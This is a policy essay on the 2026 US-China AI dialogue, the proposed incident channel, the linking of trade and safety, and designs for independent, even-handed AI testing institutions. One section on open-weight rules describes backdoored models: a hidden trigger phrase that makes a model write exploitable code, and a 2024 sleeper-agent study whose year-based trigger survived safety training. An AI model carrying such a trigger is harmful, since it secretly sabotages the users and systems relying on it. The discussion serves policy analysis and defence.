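*Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that the two countries agreed to start new talks on AI safety during Trump's visit to Beijing in May. Former American officials said the talks would give Washington insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. This is a good argument to make to Americans who distrust the talks, but it would also give Chinese officials a reason to say as little as possible.

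In *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, Liu (2026) compared the two governments' accounts of the May summit and found that they were already describing their relationship differently. Washington publicly emphasised deals and Beijing a doctrine, which Liu called "a mutually useful ambiguity".

By 21 July there were reports of an AI dialogue planned for September. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would lead the American side, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*. Paul Triolo, a partner at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, expected the two sides to try to agree on basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier AI model.

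The next day, American officials accused Moonshot of distillation, and Bessent, who was due to discuss safety with China, warned of possible sanctions against its AI companies. Reuters reported that the Commerce Department was also investigating whether Chinese firms had illegally used advanced American chips, and that Beijing was considering limits on foreign access to Chinese models in retaliation.

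Triolo told Reuters that China's response to sanctions could "scuttle" both the AI dialogue and the meeting between Trump and Xi planned for 24 September, depending on how many companies Washington targeted and how it punished them. Chinese commentators were also suspicious of the talks, according to Asia Times (2026). They said Washington wanted the talks because it feared that China was gaining the advantage in AI, and they expected more American controls whatever happened.

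### The September agreement

The dialogue went ahead despite the threat. Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York a few days before the summit, and their teams discussed AI during trade and economic consultations (Xinhua, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026). Bessent said the United States had proposed a way for each country to notify the other of AI incidents that affected national security (Roytburg, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, 2026).

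Trump's public position was much less cooperative. On the morning of the summit, he wrote that "super intelligence", his administration's new term for AI, would be a big topic, but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is". He said China took the same position. Hours later, beside Trump, Xi said that AI must always remain under human control. Xi's statement doesn't directly contradict Trump's, but he was plainly not offering to leave AI alone.

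After the summit, each government published its own account of what they had agreed. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the AI passages from both.

| Subject | White House text | Chinese government text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status | The countries "established" it | The countries agreed to establish it |
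| Purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Channel | The countries agreed to establish one for "SI incidents" | The countries agreed to establish one for "AI incidents" |

The two texts nearly match in substance, so the agreement to create a channel was not just one government's claim. Neither passage defines "incident". The difference in terms could matter because researchers normally use "superintelligence" for AI far more capable than any human, while the Trump administration uses it for AI in general. A government that read "SI incidents" narrowly could decide that a break-in by an ordinary model was not worth reporting.

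The White House also said that the two leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese text called the technology AI throughout its passage on the dialogue. The difference is trivial in itself, but it is a reason for caution when only one government reports what the leaders agreed in private.

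Beijing also didn't want the talks to look like a substitute for wider negotiations. When a reporter asked on 28 September whether the dialogue was enough to govern AI worldwide, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that the United Nations should be the main channel and that China would keep talking to the United States as well (Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026)). China had launched the World AI Cooperation Organisation in July with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy, so it had other places to promote its proposals.

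The most detailed public agenda for the November talks came from Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster. In 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, someone involved in the negotiations on the Chinese side said that time had been very short in September, so the two countries planned to take up specific problems in the next round. According to the article, they would discuss how to classify AI risks, including which kinds of behaviour amount to a serious loss of control. They would settle which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share, and what should follow if a country failed to report. They would also try to bring more countries into the discussion.

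This agenda goes well beyond the September texts and partly answers the objection that such talks lack substance. A deadline and a penalty for not reporting would give each government a reason to disclose an embarrassing failure. But Yuyuan Tantian was describing what negotiators could work on rather than what they had agreed.

### What happened in November

On 10 November Bessent said the coming summit in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. In remarks quoted in *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said he expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. He said one purpose was to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems".

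Under the four-risk analysis, how sensitive the plan to discuss testing is depends on what officials share. They could fairly safely explain their testing protocol, including who tests a model, at what stage, and who can stop its release. Exchanging the cyberattack tests themselves would be quite sensitive, because it would raise the problems that make evaluations hard to share.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the sidelines of a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. News reports said afterwards that they had agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI. According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), the phrase came from an NBC interview in which Trump said "we think it's good to have at least minimum guardrails" and added that the leaders had not gone into what "minimum" meant. On the same day he said he opposed strong regulation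 of superintelligence and would not allow it.

Neither government's September passage on AI mentions guardrails. The Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), opens with a plan for "strategic stability", trade, drugs and the return of illegal immigrants, but not AI. The interview is therefore still the only clear source for the phrase. The phrase may describe a real understanding between the two men, but nobody could check whether either government had kept to it.

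Bessent was more specific the next day, telling CNBC that the leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). This would cover far more than the 2024 understanding about nuclear weapons, though it is vaguer. A person who approves a list of a hundred targets in one minute is involved in the decision but may have little control over it. Like Trump's remark, Bessent's account came from an American official in a television interview.

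Public reports do not confirm that the formal November exchange took place. On 24 November, five days after the summit, a caption in Gilad Abiri's Caixin article still described the next round as scheduled for that month. The presidents' conversation might count as the exchange in a loose sense, since Bessent had said that the summit would advance the dialogue, but it would be a poor substitute for a day of talks between officials on reporting deadlines. Abiri proposed that the two countries next discuss what developers must do before they release a system, a question that neither September text had addressed.

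There is also no public evidence that the incident channel was operating. Two days before the summit, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. The governments may have settled these points privately, as military officers often do with such arrangements. But outsiders could not have known that week whether anyone in Beijing was ready to receive an alert about an escaped AI agent.

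### Safety, tariffs and chips in the same talks

AI was one item in a much larger negotiation. At the September summit, the two countries also extended a trade truce by two months and kept working on lower tariffs for about $30 billion of goods on each side. The White House said China would buy at least 10 million tons of American coal in 2027 and 2028, and the Associated Press reported further work on rare-earth supplies, fentanyl ingredients and military communications. Xi's main requests that week included looser American chip controls, according to Roytburg.

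Farm purchases were in dispute too. Bessent said that China was meeting its promise to buy 25 million tons of soybeans but had fallen behind on $17 billion of other agricultural goods (*Five key takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Washington* (2026)). He was also responsible for threatening sanctions over distillation and negotiating on AI safety. In Shenzhen, Trump again asked Xi to do more for American farmers, and the leaders agreed to maintain the truce, which was due to expire in January 2027.

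The public record shows that the governments put these subjects into one meeting, but not that either offered a safety commitment in return for a trade concession. The AI passages in the September texts set no conditions about tariffs, coal or chips. Triolo's July warning was about full issue linkage, in which Beijing would have cancelled safety talks to punish Washington for sanctions.

There is a good case for bundling AI with trade and other issues, because Bessent and He were already meeting about trade and could discuss AI without waiting for a new forum. Both presidents had also staked some prestige on better relations, which gave their officials a reason to produce an agreement. Chinese officials present the AI dialogue as part of the wider relationship. Guo called it integral to a constructive relationship based on "respect, fairness, and reciprocity". Bessent's formula in November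 was "balance and reciprocity", which fits his concern with trade.

Full linkage can also make possible an agreement that one side would otherwise reject. Suppose inspections of AI data centres are worth 3 to the United States but −1 to China, because of what the inspectors might see. China will refuse them. If the United States adds a trade concession worth 2 to China and −1 to itself, China gains 1 overall and the United States gains 2, so both can accept.

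An incident channel doesn't need to be tied to a trade concession if both governments would want it anyway. Tying the two together wouldn't make prompt warnings more valuable to either country, and both would lose the warnings if Congress later blocked the concession. The American proposal for notifications and Yuyuan Tantian's call for reporting rules suggest that both governments would want the channel without a concession. Inspections may require one, since they would expose more.

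Chips are awkward to offer in exchange for safety commitments because they affect how dangerous AI models can become. If the United States relaxed its controls in return for a Chinese promise about testing, Chinese developers could use the extra computing power to train more dangerous models, though they could also use it to test their models more thoroughly. Pakistan, a founding member of China's new AI organisation, raised the opposite concern at the UN Security Council in September, when its foreign minister warned that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology". A country subject to chip controls will find it hard to discuss safety without discussing the controls.

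So far the AI talks have survived more friction than analysts feared in July. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen summit, the United States announced further limits on Chinese access to advanced AI chips, and Trump and Xi still met and discussed AI. But a working channel is harder to sustain than a summit. The November exchange has not been publicly confirmed, though nothing public links this to the new chip limits, and a crowded schedule could explain it just as well. Analysts cited in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expected the chip limits and the unfinished tariff deal to test the improved relationship. If the truce lapses in January, the same officials would have to negotiate over new tariffs while deciding who should answer an AI alert.

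## How can AI safety institutions be protected from misuse?

In 2026 US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the AI safety talks with China while also threatening sanctions on Chinese AI companies and pressing Beijing to buy more farm goods. When he raised a safety concern, Chinese officials could not easily tell whether it was really about safety or was meant to support his other demands. Governments can reduce this confusion by giving safety work its own staff, rules of evidence and deadlines. A determined president could still override these arrangements, but it would be harder to do so without being noticed.

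### Separating testers from trade negotiators

Officials who both test AI models and negotiate over tariffs can hold back a favourable result until the other government makes a concession, or publish a damaging one just before a summit. CAISI is vulnerable to this because it belongs to the Commerce Department, which also runs export controls, and the commerce secretary can dismiss its leaders at will. NIST (2026) wrote in February that CAISI would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in international discussions of testing, as well as for high-quality measurement, but those aims conflict whenever an accurate result would embarrass an American company.

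Political control can also delay useful warnings. Daniel Remler, who led AI diplomacy at the US State Department, recalls in Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* that CAISI tested the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but the results stayed inside the government for months because the Commerce Department's leaders were indecisive. Meanwhile, companies had to decide without the results whether to use the model.

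Rasser wants Congress to create an independent AI security review agency with CAISI as its technical core. Its leaders would serve fixed, staggered terms, so a new president could not replace them all at once. Congress would fund it directly, because an agency funded by company fees may hesitate to upset those companies. By his account, CAISI has only about 30 staff and has received about $30 million in total since 2024, while an outside estimate says a properly equipped centre would cost $84 million a year. An agency as small as CAISI might still depend on the companies for expertise, even if it were independent of the trade negotiators.

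Private testers need similar protection. In September 2026 more than 100 researchers and others signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which sets terms for outside evaluators working inside AI companies. Under these terms, companies should not own or govern the evaluators, do other significant business with them, or make payment depend on their findings. Companies should also admit several organisations and let them publish their disagreements. The payment rule would suit government agencies too, since an agency whose budget grows each time it finds a foreign threat has a reason to keep finding threats.

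Even independent testers cannot prevent misuse if ministers choose which models get tested. A fixed rule would make this misuse harder. For example, the agency could test every model above a certain level of ability or use, wherever it comes from, and publish each result within 30 days.

### Using the same tests for domestic and foreign models

Testing foreign and domestic models identically makes selective regulation harder, because a government cannot ban a foreign model for a weakness it has measured and tolerated in a domestic one. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposes requiring every sufficiently capable model, American or Chinese, to pass safety tests covering cyberattack skills, help with biological weapons and escape from human control before it enters the US market. China would find it hard to object to the principle, since it already requires foreign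 and domestic developers to pass a review before they offer a model to the public, although that review concerns political content.

A single standard for all models can still discriminate through its choice of tests. Remler also favours a single standard, which NIST would write with American developers. He would test how easily a model can be jailbroken or hijacked, whether it contains backdoors, and whether it shows ideological alignment with a foreign adversary. An American model could fail the hijacking test as easily as a Chinese one, but it could hardly fail the ideological test by repeating Washington's views. An even-handed ideological test would have to look for propaganda from any government.

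He adds that on current evidence no Chinese model would come close to passing. He may be right about the whole set of tests, although GLM-5.2 did fairly well in CAISI's hijacking tests. If the people who write a standard already expect a particular country to fail it, someone else should set the pass mark.

A performance threshold, such as a maximum success rate for hijacking attacks, shows developers what to fix, but it can also be a disguised ban on foreign models. Suppose five of ten simulated attacks succeed against the best domestic model and six succeed against a foreign competitor. A limit of five would exclude only the foreign model, even though the difference in danger is small. To guard against this, the agency should explain what harm the limit is meant to prevent and set the limit before testing any models.

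If a testing agency publishes its tests, developers can train their models on the questions. The agency could publish its methods, limits and sample questions, but keep the current questions private until it replaces them. Several laboratories could each hold a separate private set of questions, so that no single government controls the result.

The US standards agency NIST's history with encryption shows how much openness matters. In 1997 it invited cryptographers anywhere in the world to propose a new standard cipher. Experts publicly tried to break the 15 candidates for about two years, and in 2000 NIST chose a design by two Belgians that is now used worldwide. A few years later NIST approved a random-number generator, Dual EC, that the National Security Agency had promoted. Whoever chose its built-in constants could have kept a secret key for predicting its output. Two researchers pointed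 this out in 2007, leaked documents deepened the suspicion in 2013, and NIST withdrew the generator the next year. Foreign governments have reason to consider both episodes when deciding whether to trust an AI test from NIST.

### Two drafts of a rule on open-weight models

Suppose a government fears that criminals will use open-weight models to hack into hospitals. Its lawyers draft two versions of a rule. The origin-based version forbids companies to host or use an open-weight model if its developer is under a rival state's jurisdiction. The capability-based version forbids anyone to release or host an open-weight model that completes more than three of ten simulated attacks after testers have removed its safeguards.

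| Invented model | Attacks completed | Origin-based draft | Capability-based draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home-Strong | 6 of 10 | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Home-Weak | 1 of 10 | Allowed | Allowed |
| Rival-Strong | 6 of 10 | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Rival-Weak | 1 of 10 | Forbidden | Allowed |

The origin-based draft gets two of the four models wrong by its own stated purpose. It leaves Home-Strong available to criminals, though that model is as dangerous as Rival-Strong. It also stops a shop from using Rival-Weak to answer customers' questions.

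The capability-based draft classifies all four correctly, but neither draft keeps Rival-Strong away from criminals. Its developer can publish the weights abroad, and criminals can then download them without going through a licensed host. The capability-based draft mainly helps by stopping the release of Home-Strong, so in practice its main burden falls on a domestic developer. That developer will complain, with some justification, that it has lost its product while an equally dangerous foreign one circulates freely. A matching limit in the rival country would address this complaint and remove most of the danger.

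Suppose the developer of Rival-Weak has hidden a backdoor in it. Whenever a request contains a certain phrase, the model writes code with a subtle flaw that the developer knows how to exploit. The model still completes only one attack in ten, so the capability-based draft allows it. To find the backdoor, testers would have to guess the phrase. If it consists of five words from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are 10²⁰ possibilities, and a billion attempts would cover one in a hundred billion of them.

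In 2024, researchers led by a team at Anthropic built a model with a hidden trigger. It wrote sound code when the request gave the year as 2023 but inserted flaws when the year was 2024, and ordinary safety training did not remove this behaviour. Governments on both sides worry about such triggers. Lohn (2026) told a US congressional commission that the Chinese Communist Party's need to control information makes it acutely aware that developers might be able to trigger their AI systems.

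Some triggers are easier to guess. Remler reports that the security company CrowdStrike found DeepSeek-R1 up to 50% more likely to write code with severe vulnerabilities when the request mentioned subjects the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive. This is a hazard for anyone using the model to write software, but it is weaker evidence of sabotage, because training a model to avoid certain subjects may also have impaired its performance on other tasks.

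The origin-based draft would keep the backdoored Rival-Weak out of lawful businesses. But a bribed employee, or a hacker who tampered with the training data, could have planted a backdoor in Home-Weak too, and the draft would do nothing about it. A developer's nationality therefore roughly indicates who might want to hide a flaw, but not whether a flaw exists.

A better law would apply the capability limit to every open-weight model and bar models by origin only for uses where a hidden flaw could be disastrous, such as writing software for the power grid. Remler objects that the boundary between critical and ordinary uses is unstable, because code written for a startup may later reach a defence contractor. But the contractor can inspect code before installing it, and should do so no matter whose model wrote it.

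### Remedies, routes back and expiry dates

A government that can only approve or ban a model may use a small flaw to justify a total ban. The June 2026 order against Anthropic, issued over a reported way to bypass two models' safeguards, led to a worldwide shutdown. Rasser proposes graduated remedies instead.

| Finding | Remedy |
|---|---|
| A narrow way round the safeguards | A patch and monitoring |
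| Moderate help to people misusing the model | Conditions on its use, narrower access and fuller records |
| A high-risk ability with safeguards that users can bypass | Temporary restrictions, controlled access and required repairs |
| An acute threat to national security | An emergency order and a classified review |

The agency would normally take 30 days to review a model before its release, while the developer ran its own tests. In an emergency, it would have 72 hours to check the alleged danger. It could then make a temporary order, but would have to issue a written decision within 30 days. The government would bear the burden of proof, and an order would lapse if the agency missed a deadline.

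Developers spend months testing their own models, but Rasser argues that 72 hours is realistic for the agency because it would be checking one specific claim against measurements it already had. This is plausible for models from the five American companies that let CAISI test before release, and for foreign open-weight models, which the agency can download. A closed foreign model would be much harder to check in time.

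An official who wanted to hurt a competitor could still call every flaw an acute threat. Requiring written reasons and court review would make that risky, though a ruling may come long after the competitor has lost customers.

Every restriction should also specify what would end it. Remler recommends that the Commerce Department use its supply-chain powers against Chinese models, and one of his precedents shows why such a condition can be hard to define. In June 2024 the department banned antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky because Russian law could force the company to help the country's intelligence services. Kaspersky could not regain access by fixing its software, because the ban did not depend on the software's quality. When the supplier is the hazard, the government could offer another way to regain access, such as selling the business to an owner outside the rival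 state's control. If no option would be safe enough, the government should at least limit the ban to the uses that justify it.

Expiry dates are meant to stop emergency measures from becoming permanent through neglect, but they often fail. The emergency that the United States declared over Iran in November 1979 lapses unless the president renews it each year, and every president since has renewed it. An expiry date works better if renewal requires new evidence, preferably from someone other than the officials who imposed the measure.

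Rasser would make the whole agency expire unless Congress reauthorised it after a review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes. Congress could then close an agency controlled by the industry, but the industry could also use the deadline to get rid of one that is doing its job. Rules made by presidential order are even less secure. Within hours of returning to office, President Trump cancelled a requirement that leading laboratories share safety test results with the government (Loesel, 2026, *Washington Doesn’t Need Beijing’s AI Playbook*).

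### Checking secret evidence

A government sometimes learns of a danger from a spy or an intercepted message, and publishing the evidence would expose the source. But secrecy also lets a government hide that it has no good evidence. China never explained what was wrong with Micron's chips, and the United States did not publish the finding behind the June order.

American policy has since become more secretive. In August 2026 the Trump administration finished a voluntary framework for reviewing the most capable models but did not release it, according to Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. In June OpenAI had limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to selected partners at the government's request, and in July the administration approved a general launch. The think tank, a frequent critic of Trump, warns that he could secretly delay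 one company's model while approving a competitor in which his family had invested, though it does not allege that he has done so. Outsiders would struggle to detect such favouritism because they cannot compare decisions with the unpublished rules.

Foreigners know even less about the framework. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the London think tank RUSI, points out that the presidential order behind it uses a classified threshold to decide which models the US government sees first. The framework was still unpublished in October, and Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders did not know whether it stops companies from sharing models with other governments. If it does, even a close ally could lose the chance to check an American finding.

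Independent reviewers with security clearance could examine the secret evidence and publish as much of their reasoning as possible. The agency in Rasser's plan would have to issue unclassified findings alongside its classified ones. British courts go further in some national security cases by appointing a special advocate, a cleared lawyer who challenges the secret evidence on behalf of the person it concerns. This protection is imperfect because advocates generally cannot discuss the case with that person after seeing the evidence. A developer who could explain that an alleged backdoor was an ordinary update tool might therefore never hear the allegation.

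An international body can use intelligence without having to trust whoever supplied it. After the 1991 Gulf War revealed secret nuclear sites in Iraq, the IAEA began to consider material from national intelligence services but kept its own means of checking it. Only a few staff members, bound by confidentiality agreements, saw the material, and some governments briefed only the director general and a handful of others. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) recommends similar procedures for AI. The arrangement depends on powerful states trusting the director general, and the United States and China would struggle to agree on a candidate.

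### Mutual recognition and the network of institutes

With mutual recognition of test results, an AI developer would not have to repeat tests abroad, and officials there would lose an opportunity to obstruct the company. The International Electrotechnical Commission offers a model. Its testing laboratories review one another's work, and Trager and colleagues note that it forbids countries to repeat the tests, partly to keep the process from becoming political.

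Developers may all go to the most lenient laboratory. Having laboratories review each other's work helps prevent this, as does giving countries the right to suspend recognition of a laboratory whose results prove unreliable. A country could abuse that right, so it should have to show which results were wrong.

Rasser would begin with America's allies. They would first recognise each other's security evaluations, then agree on common tests, and perhaps align their export controls much later. He also expects an American certificate to help American companies sell abroad. Allies may notice that this gives Washington a commercial reason to promote it.

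They may also doubt that the political conditions exist. *Transatlantic cooperation on AI and national security* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, describes a grand strategic agreement on AI between the United States and the EU as unfeasible for now. Smaller steps are easier. One option in *Looking ahead* (2025) is for British and EU officials to align how they measure risks, so that each side can rely on the other's measurements and still make its own decisions about them.

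Governments already have a forum for this technical work, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which they founded in 2024. Its *Mission Statement* listed research and common testing practices among its priorities and raised the possibility of joint tests. At a meeting in San Diego, the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

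The network has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. They met in Seoul in July 2026 and completed their first guidance on best practice, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). After the San Diego meeting, UK AISI wrote that evaluators had not yet settled how to test whole AI systems, which combine a model with tools and other software. The members share methods, but the network does not issue certificates that they must accept.

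China is not a member of the network, although it launched a counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, in February 2025. Its absence lets members discuss how to measure hacking skills without showing a rival their best techniques, but it also weakens the network's results as evidence. Remler suggests that standing joint assessments by close partners would make it harder for Beijing to dismiss restrictions as American protectionism. Such assessments may persuade Brazil or Indonesia, but they are less likely to persuade China, which would see ten governments, most of them American allies, judging its companies by tests it had no part in writing.

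Chinese membership could be partial. Chinese scientists could join the work on statistics, or on how to report a model's refusals, and stay out of sessions on cyberattacks. Joint testing of open-weight models would be an even simpler start. An American and a Chinese laboratory could download the same version of GLM-5.3 and of an American open-weight model, run an agreed public test separately, and publish their scores on the same day, without needing access to each other's secrets. Neither government could easily call the test rigged if the scores matched, and the scientists would have a technical question to answer if they differed.

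### Protecting the incident channel

The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to create a channel for AI incidents. Either government could misuse it by refusing to answer during a trade dispute, or by treating the other's honest report as grounds for sanctions. The second misuse may do more harm, because a government that has been sanctioned for an honest report is unlikely to report the next incident.

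Technical officers could run the warning channel between the American and Chinese governments around the clock, and have authority to send warnings without waiting for a minister's approval. A written rule could bar both governments from using a report as evidence in trade or sanctions cases, much as Annex 13 keeps air accident investigations separate from blame. The rule should cover only the report itself, because otherwise a company could escape the consequences of an attack by confessing to it. *Looking ahead* suggests handling highly sensitive incidents, such as break-ins at AI companies, separately from a shared register, and American and Chinese officials could do the same.

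Even under such a rule, a government could use a report to find other evidence and then deny the connection. Regular test messages would at least show whether anyone was still answering, which would make a decision to stop harder to hide.

### Trade limits that enforce safety

Trade measures can sometimes support safety work, even if trade disputes are kept out of it. Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organization that would certify whole jurisdictions, based on whether they had adopted minimum rules for civilian AI and could enforce them. National regulators would supervise the companies, so most technical secrets would stay in the country, though a small country could ask the organisation to do the monitoring for it.

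Members would refuse to import goods whose supply chains used AI from an uncertified country. They could also withhold advanced chips from such countries. In the stronger version of the plan, a country would have to write these trade limits into its own law to obtain a certificate. Enforcement would then be automatic, and a government that wanted to exempt a friendly country would have to change its law and risk its own certificate. But if a country with a very large market left, the arrangement could collapse.

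The plan is modelled on aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) sets common standards and audits how well each country supervises its airlines, but it does not close any country's airspace. The US Federal Aviation Administration can keep out a country's airlines if that supervision falls short of ICAO's standards.

A still closer precedent is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. From 1990 its members could not import CFCs from countries outside the treaty, and from 1993 they could not export CFCs to those countries. Members later extended the import ban to products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators. Without these limits, a factory could have escaped the treaty by moving to a country that had not joined. South Korea, a large exporter of manufactured goods, joined in 1992, and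 the trade limits were probably an important reason. By 2009 every member of the United Nations had joined.

Commercial motives were plentiful in the Montreal Protocol negotiations. Some European negotiators suspected that American chemical companies wanted strict limits on CFCs because they were ahead in developing substitutes. Several features kept the treaty's trade measures from becoming ordinary protectionism. Members had to cut their own use of CFCs, so their manufacturers bore the costs too. A laboratory could identify a CFC whatever country it came from. A country outside the treaty could avoid the trade limits by showing that it met the treaty's requirements. Poorer countries got about ten extra years to comply, and from the early 1990s a fund paid for converting their factories.

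The treaty's members also considered restricting goods made with CFCs but no longer containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with the chemicals. They could not have applied this restriction fairly, and in 1993 they decided that it was not feasible. The import ban that Trager and colleagues propose would be even harder to apply fairly. Customs officers cannot tell whether an engineer used an uncertified model to design a chair, so they would have to guess, and they could suspect a rival's chairs more often. Limits on the models, on access to them over the internet and on chips would be easier to apply evenly.

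The plan also offers China less than the Montreal Protocol offered its members, which escaped the trade limits if they met the protocol's terms. Trager and colleagues expect that a certificate would probably be necessary for importing advanced AI technology but not sufficient, because governments would keep their other export restrictions. China could therefore accept the rules and still not receive American chips. Unless certification brought China some definite benefit, Chinese officials would have reason to see the organisation as another layer of chip controls.

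Trager and colleagues suggest that an international AI safety institution reserve board seats for the countries with the most advanced AI industries at the time, as the IAEA does for nuclear technology. This would give both China and the United States a seat. They admit that the great powers' interests diverge more over AI than over aviation or nuclear proliferation, and that some states might use inspections to learn about their rivals' companies.

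| | Rasser | Remler | Trager and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who assesses | An independent American agency | CAISI, often with allies | National regulators, audited by an international organisation |
| What leads to a restriction | A validated security finding | Test results, then Chinese jurisdiction | A country's failure to meet minimum rules |
| How it ends | Repair of the fault, a missed deadline or a court ruling | No general route | Certification of the country |
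| Main opening for misuse | Exaggerating a threat to reach the top of the ladder | Banning a Chinese model that passed the tests | Political control of certification |

Rasser's plan has the best protection against a hasty or disguised ban, and Congress could adopt it without asking another government. Remler's would give outsiders more evidence to judge by, because he wants to base restrictions on published test results and write standards that apply to every country's models. But the regular public tests he calls for are of Chinese models, and he wants the United States to "degrade" China's AI developers through tighter export controls and sanctions. If the same officials ran the tests and that campaign, few people in China would believe the results. Trager and colleagues' plan is the only one of the three that could bind both the United States and China, but it is by far the hardest to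 achieve.

### Would neutral tests favour large companies?

A safety test can be neutral between countries and still help the companies that are already ahead. A review that costs $2 million is a small expense for a company worth hundreds of billions but might force a university laboratory to close. Large companies also know the regulators and can lend them experts. *Regulate, Don't Ban* notes that Anthropic supports safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, and also favours measures against distillation that would fall mainly on its Chinese open-weight competitors.

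Exempting weaker models from testing would spare most small developers, and public money could pay for testing the rest. Outsiders should also be able to propose and challenge tests, as they did in the contest for the encryption standard. Open-weight developers would still be at some disadvantage, because users can strip the safeguards from a model they have downloaded. Tests can fairly count this as a hazard if they measure it accurately and also cover hazards peculiar to closed models, such as a developer's power to change or withdraw the model without warning.

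### Will states let anyone else decide on their security?

Probably not, and most of these safeguards do not require it. The American agency would answer to Congress and American courts. The network's members share measurements but make their own decisions. Even in aviation, a national authority decides whose aircraft may land.

A government can keep the final decision on whether to ban a model and still accept a duty to explain it. Suppose an independent laboratory finds that a Chinese model meets the American limit, and the president bans it anyway. If the law requires him to publish the test result and his reason for overriding it, Congress and foreign governments can judge that reason. He may have a good reason, such as intelligence about a backdoor, but he could not pretend that the model had failed the test.

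Some writers want to go further. *Regulate, Don't Ban* suggests that the United States invite China to help build a neutral international agency whose assessments all governments would accept. Tech Policy Press' *How the US and China Can Step Back* favours having a neutral technical body set standards and authorised auditors apply them. For closed models, either plan would require the two countries to let foreigners examine some of their most valuable technology. Neither country is likely to agree to that soon, so such a body would do better to begin with open-weight models.

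### Does separation waste useful leverage?

Linking trade to AI safety can help. A trade concession might persuade China to accept inspections it would otherwise refuse, and a strict ban on linking the two would rule out that bargain. The Montreal Protocol used the threat of lost trade to get countries to protect the ozone layer, and the pressure ended when a country dealt with the hazard. But if Washington closed the channel for sharing AI incident warnings until China bought more soybeans, the pressure would have nothing to do with AI, and Americans would miss those warnings in the meantime.

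Governments could offer trade concessions in exchange for safety commitments while promising never to suspend safety work over a trade dispute, but that promise would be hard to keep. If China accepted inspections in return for lower tariffs and a later US president raised them again, Beijing would probably expel the inspectors. One-off payments are safer than concessions that either side can withdraw. For example, once the Montreal Protocol's fund had paid to convert a refrigerator factory, donors could not take back the new equipment over a trade dispute.
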